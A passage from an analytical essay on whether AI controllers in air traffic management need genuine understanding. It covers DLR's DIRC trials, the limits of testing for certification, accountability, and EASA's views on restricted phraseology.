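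SMART plans routes and schedules, so Beyer overstated its role by describing it as a system that holds lives in its hands. Buckendorf's reassurance depends on managers being able to recognise a bad recommendation, but nobody can check 200 sources of data by hand. EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. According to the British case study, this is because people who mostly monitor good automation gradually lose the mental picture of the traffic that they would need to correct it.

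The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has gone further in simulation with DIRC, a digital controller that can take over some tasks from a human controller. The two can reassign tasks as they work. DLR's *AI opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit* (2026) reports that such pairs handled up to 25 per cent more traffic than the current maximum for a sector. DLR's *AI-Driven Automation and Flexibility for Air Traffic Control* adds that European controllers took part and that the pairs worked safely and efficiently.

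This is promising, but "up to" describes the best result, and neither account gives the number of controllers or describes any errors. One of DLR's aims is to let a single person run a sector with DIRC's help. The Zurich controller was working alone before the collision over Überlingen. If DIRC stopped during a busy period, one person could be left alone with a quarter more traffic than the sector's limit, so the most useful test would be to switch it off then.

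DLR also found that people's trust in a system depends on more than its performance. They need training and need to know what the system can and cannot do, and new functions should arrive gradually. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DLR studies human-AI collaboration for future flight operations* reports that pilots in the same project wanted to know why a system recommended something so they could check it against their own experience.

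### Is tested performance enough?

None of these bodies based a decision on whether a machine understands its words, and some people would say they were right not to. Pilots obey TCAS because of what it does in the last half-minute before a possible collision, and examiners license human controllers largely on how they perform in exams. Engineers can repeat a test and agree on the result, but philosophers have disagreed about the Chinese room argument since 1980.

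The trouble is the amount of testing this would take for a job as large as a controller's. Suppose a machine has a small chance *p* of a serious failure in any hour, independently of other hours. The chance that it gets through *n* hours without one is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a machine has a small chance *p* of failing seriously in any hour, the chance that it runs for *n* hours without a serious failure falls to 5 per cent when *n* is about 3 ÷ *p*. An authority that wanted to be 95 per cent confident that serious failures happen less than once in ten million hours (an invented target) would therefore need 30 million hours without one. Even if the machine ran all 32 of London's basic sectors day and night, this would take about 107 years, and the count might have to restart with a new version of the software. Simulation is much faster, but its results hold only if the simulator is accurate.

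That shortfall is the best reason to care about understanding. An authority relies on people's general knowledge to cover the cases it cannot test. A machine without such knowledge might pass every test and then fail as the taxi models did after a detour.

But the controllers handling Flight 52 knew about fuel, and the plane still crashed. An engineer can also learn something about untested cases by changing a machine's internal records, without settling what those records are about. The argument is therefore a good reason to look inside the machine, but it gives no separate support to the semantic notion.

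Authorities can also reduce the number of untested cases the machine faces by limiting where it may work. Unusual cases still arise, and a person who may have been doing little but watching for hours has to handle them.

### Responsibility and dealing with people

Another argument for understanding concerns responsibility when something goes wrong. A controller who clears an aircraft to climb takes responsibility for that clearance. Investigators can ask for the controller's reasons, and the controller can admit a mistake or defend breaking a rule in an emergency. A machine that means nothing by "climb" cannot answer for the clearance in this way, so if it replaces the controller, there may be nobody left to hold responsible.

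The FAA would say that someone is always accountable, because designers and operators are responsible for what they build and use. The CAA is less definite. It wants clear procedures for deciding who is accountable after a hazardous incident, and its list of possibilities includes the human operator, the flight crew and "the ATM system itself" (the air traffic management system). Holding software accountable would probably achieve little, since it cannot pay compensation or lose a licence.

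Understanding would not make the software responsible. A ten-year-old understands "climb", but no court would hold the child responsible for a collision. A court can hold a company liable whether or not its product understands anything. The harder problem is fairness to the people who still supervise the software. A supervisor who has a few seconds to accept or reject a recommendation may be blamed for an error that nobody could have spotted in that time, even if the machine understood the words it used.

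The FAA tells pilots not to think of a system as someone they can reason or negotiate with. That is sensible advice about cockpit equipment, but a crew that cannot climb has to negotiate with the controller over the radio. This is a strong reason to require that a machine on the frequency respond well to objections, though responding well is understanding only in the functional sense.

### Could understanding be a drawback?

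An essay in The Conversation argues that we should not want our tools to understand us as people do. It cites the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who said that bees can in a sense understand one another's reports of food. The essay points out that the hive would be a mess if bees could also question each other's motives and grow resentful. A satellite navigation device that argued about the route would be no better. The essay favours voice assistants that recognise speech accurately and respond to context but are not capable of blame, gratitude or pride. A controlling machine would likewise be worse if it took offence at a rude crew.

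The argument works only if anything that understands must also have these attitudes. Sloman thought a machine without motives of its own might still understand well enough to be a servant. A machine could then connect "climb" with height, traffic and fuel without minding how anyone spoke to it. The essay might not call this understanding in the everyday sense, but then the disagreement is mostly about what "understanding" means.

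A more practical worry is that a machine that interprets language freely can go wrong in more ways than one that accepts only fixed phrases. EASA notes that natural conversation increases the chance of misinterpretation, and that a restricted vocabulary with strict word order makes errors easier to spot. Controllers use standard phrases for the same reason. So in routine traffic, a machine with less flexible language might well be safer.

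This stops being true in emergencies, when, as Falzon warned, controllers may return to ordinary language. EASA wants a system to be able to switch between the two kinds of language depending on the situation and how well the conversation is going. To do this, it suggests switching to the restricted kind when performance gets worse. A machine that followed only that suggestion might require standard phrases just when a frightened crew had stopped using them.
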